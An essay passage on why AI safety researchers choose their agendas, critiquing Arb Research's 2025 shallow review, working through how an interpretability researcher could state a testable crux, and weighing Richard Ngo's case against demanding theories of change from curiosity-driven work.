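The widest survey of researchers' reasons comes from the consultancy Arb Research. The latest edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers about 70 agendas and contains about 800 links, up from 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Many entries give a theory of change, some critics, the funders and a rough staff count. The reviewers call it shallow because they specialize in almost none of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each entry.

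They collected more than 3,000 links, used language models to filter and sort them, and then went through the results by hand. They used only public information. Ten friends who work in AI safety reviewed the draft, and the reviewers asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. They thank Nanda, Wentworth and Kulveit, among others, for comments. They don't report how many of the 50 replied, or that anyone confirmed the theory of change given for their own agenda.

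Some of these theories are plainly reconstructions. On the review's website, *Inoculation prompting* (2025) describes a method in which researchers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it won't learn to misbehave in general. *Inference-time* (2025) covers steering, which Anthropic used in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two entries give the same theory of change, word for word. It is a list of assumptions, including that alignment is "a superficial feature" and that dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment.

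In the full review, this passage describes a whole family of methods, which the reviewers call "leaderless and unselfconscious". They estimate that more than 500 people work on it. A critic can use the list to see what might have to be true for these methods to be enough. The list is little evidence of why any of the 500 chose the work, and a single list for so many people probably hides many differences among them.

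*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) has a more specific theory, in which researchers use simple tools to get quick, measurable results on concrete safety problems. The people listed under the theory include Amodei, who had argued for something much more ambitious, and the philosopher David Chalmers. A newcomer could easily assume that everyone listed holds the theory.

The reviewers also made mistakes that only insiders were likely to catch. Someone from the company AE Studio pointed out that the entry on its work gave three papers the wrong titles, apparently invented by a language model. The links led to real work, but the only criticism listed in the entry didn't exist, and its link was a placeholder. Arb Research had invited corrections, so publishing the entry at least gave the company a chance to object. The reviewers admit that their coverage of critics is probably poor in general,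 partly because technical critiques are rare.

A newcomer who has heard only one argument for one agenda still benefits greatly from 70 short, partly unreliable alternatives. But because the reviewers relied on public documents, they could hardly have found reasons that researchers give only in private conversation.

### From a vague reason to a crux

The invented interpretability researcher might tell a funder that understanding today's models will help people make future ones safe. It is hard to imagine an observation that would prove her wrong, because she hasn't said which models, what kind of help or by when. The reason she relies on is that findings about today's models will hold for later ones. She could publish it like this:

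- Belief: most of what my team learns about one model will hold for the next.
- Test: before the next version of a particular open-weight model comes out, I will publish 20 findings about the current version. Each will explain how to locate and alter some internal activity, and how the model's answers should change. A finding holds if the same procedure has at least half as large an effect on the new version.
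- Date: I will publish the results by the end of 2027.
- Consequence: if fewer than 10 findings hold, I will start no more studies of single models, and will tell my students and funders why.

The developer publishes the model, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat the test. The threshold is also reasonably fair to her. Suppose each finding has a 70% chance of holding if her belief is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. If the findings are independent, she will wrongly stop about 2% of the time and wrongly continue about 5% of the time. With only 10 findings and a threshold of 5, those figures rise to about 5% and 15%. Findings from one team are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true error rates would be higher. She could also pick 20 easy findings, unless a sceptical colleague chose them for her.

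She could have written an equally precise statement about her public argument, promising that her team's lie detector would catch 90% of the lies in some test by the same date. If it failed, she would carry on as before, because she never expected it to work. A date and a measurable result therefore aren't enough to make a statement a crux. The statement also needs a consequence that she would accept, and readers will find out whether she accepts it only if the test goes badly.

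### The case against asking

Ngo wants researchers to publish their cruxes, but he is also one of the sharpest critics of asking them for a theory of change. Commenting on Google DeepMind's new plan for interpretability, he wrote that it is "nearly impossible" to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He imagined Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He called this a provocative version of his view. More moderately, he thinks that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that constantly reasoning about impact steers people away from it.

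In the worked example, a researcher who needs 20 findings that will still hold when the model changes has a reason to study effects that are easy to measure. She may set aside a strange result that she can't yet turn into a prediction, although she might have learned more from it than from the 20 findings.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for the same reason that Einstein and Planck are. One commenter replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so people who think such work can reduce the risk from AI should generally prefer it. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that people now worry about.

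Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the rise of deep learning put this on hold in favour of results that were easier to measure. He admitted history is easy to fit to a theory afterwards, but suggested checking whether many researchers had stayed away from deep learning because it explained so little about cognition. He suspected they had, but hadn't looked it up.

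Asking researchers for reasons can also make them rationalise more. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes how researchers came to judge their work by whether it would advance alignment more than AI capabilities. He thinks this began as a background consideration and became much more important as effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, gained influence in the field. People then had to justify research by its expected consequences, which he believes made them less rational. Applicants who tailor their stated motives to a funder's list may also find those motives harder to give up after defending them in public.

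### Declaring curiosity

Ngo's two positions are compatible, because a crux need not be a forecast of benefits. A researcher can say that she works on neural networks because they fascinate her and will leave if she learns nothing that surprises her in two years. This passes the refutation test, and she no longer needs to invent a reason. Ngo similarly asks for deep understanding and leaves its uses open.

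Her curiosity explains why she does the work, but not why anyone should fund it. A funder would need a separate argument, such as that able people who follow their curiosity make useful discoveries often enough to be worth funding. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI show that a funder can have its own reasons for supporting research it doubts, but MIRI had a long record and well-known supporters. A newcomer who has just read Coefficient Giving's list of threat models, and has 300 words to persuade it, would be unwise to use them to describe how much she enjoys the mathematics. Permitting researchers to be honest may not be enough, since the British research councils did so and some academics still felt they had to exaggerate.

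Employers probably vary more. Arb Research quotes Altman saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". If he is right about OpenAI, an established researcher there could admit to curiosity with very little risk. Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepts projects that start from curiosity, but warns that intellectually satisfying work may not be important and wants researchers to avoid getting lost in it. An applicant to such a team would still benefit from mentioning a practical problem.

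Declaring curiosity as a motive is therefore least risky for people who already have a job and a reputation. Funders could change this by awarding some grants solely on past work, without asking about impact. Their donors would have to accept that some money meant to prevent a catastrophe would go to people who mainly want to satisfy their curiosity.
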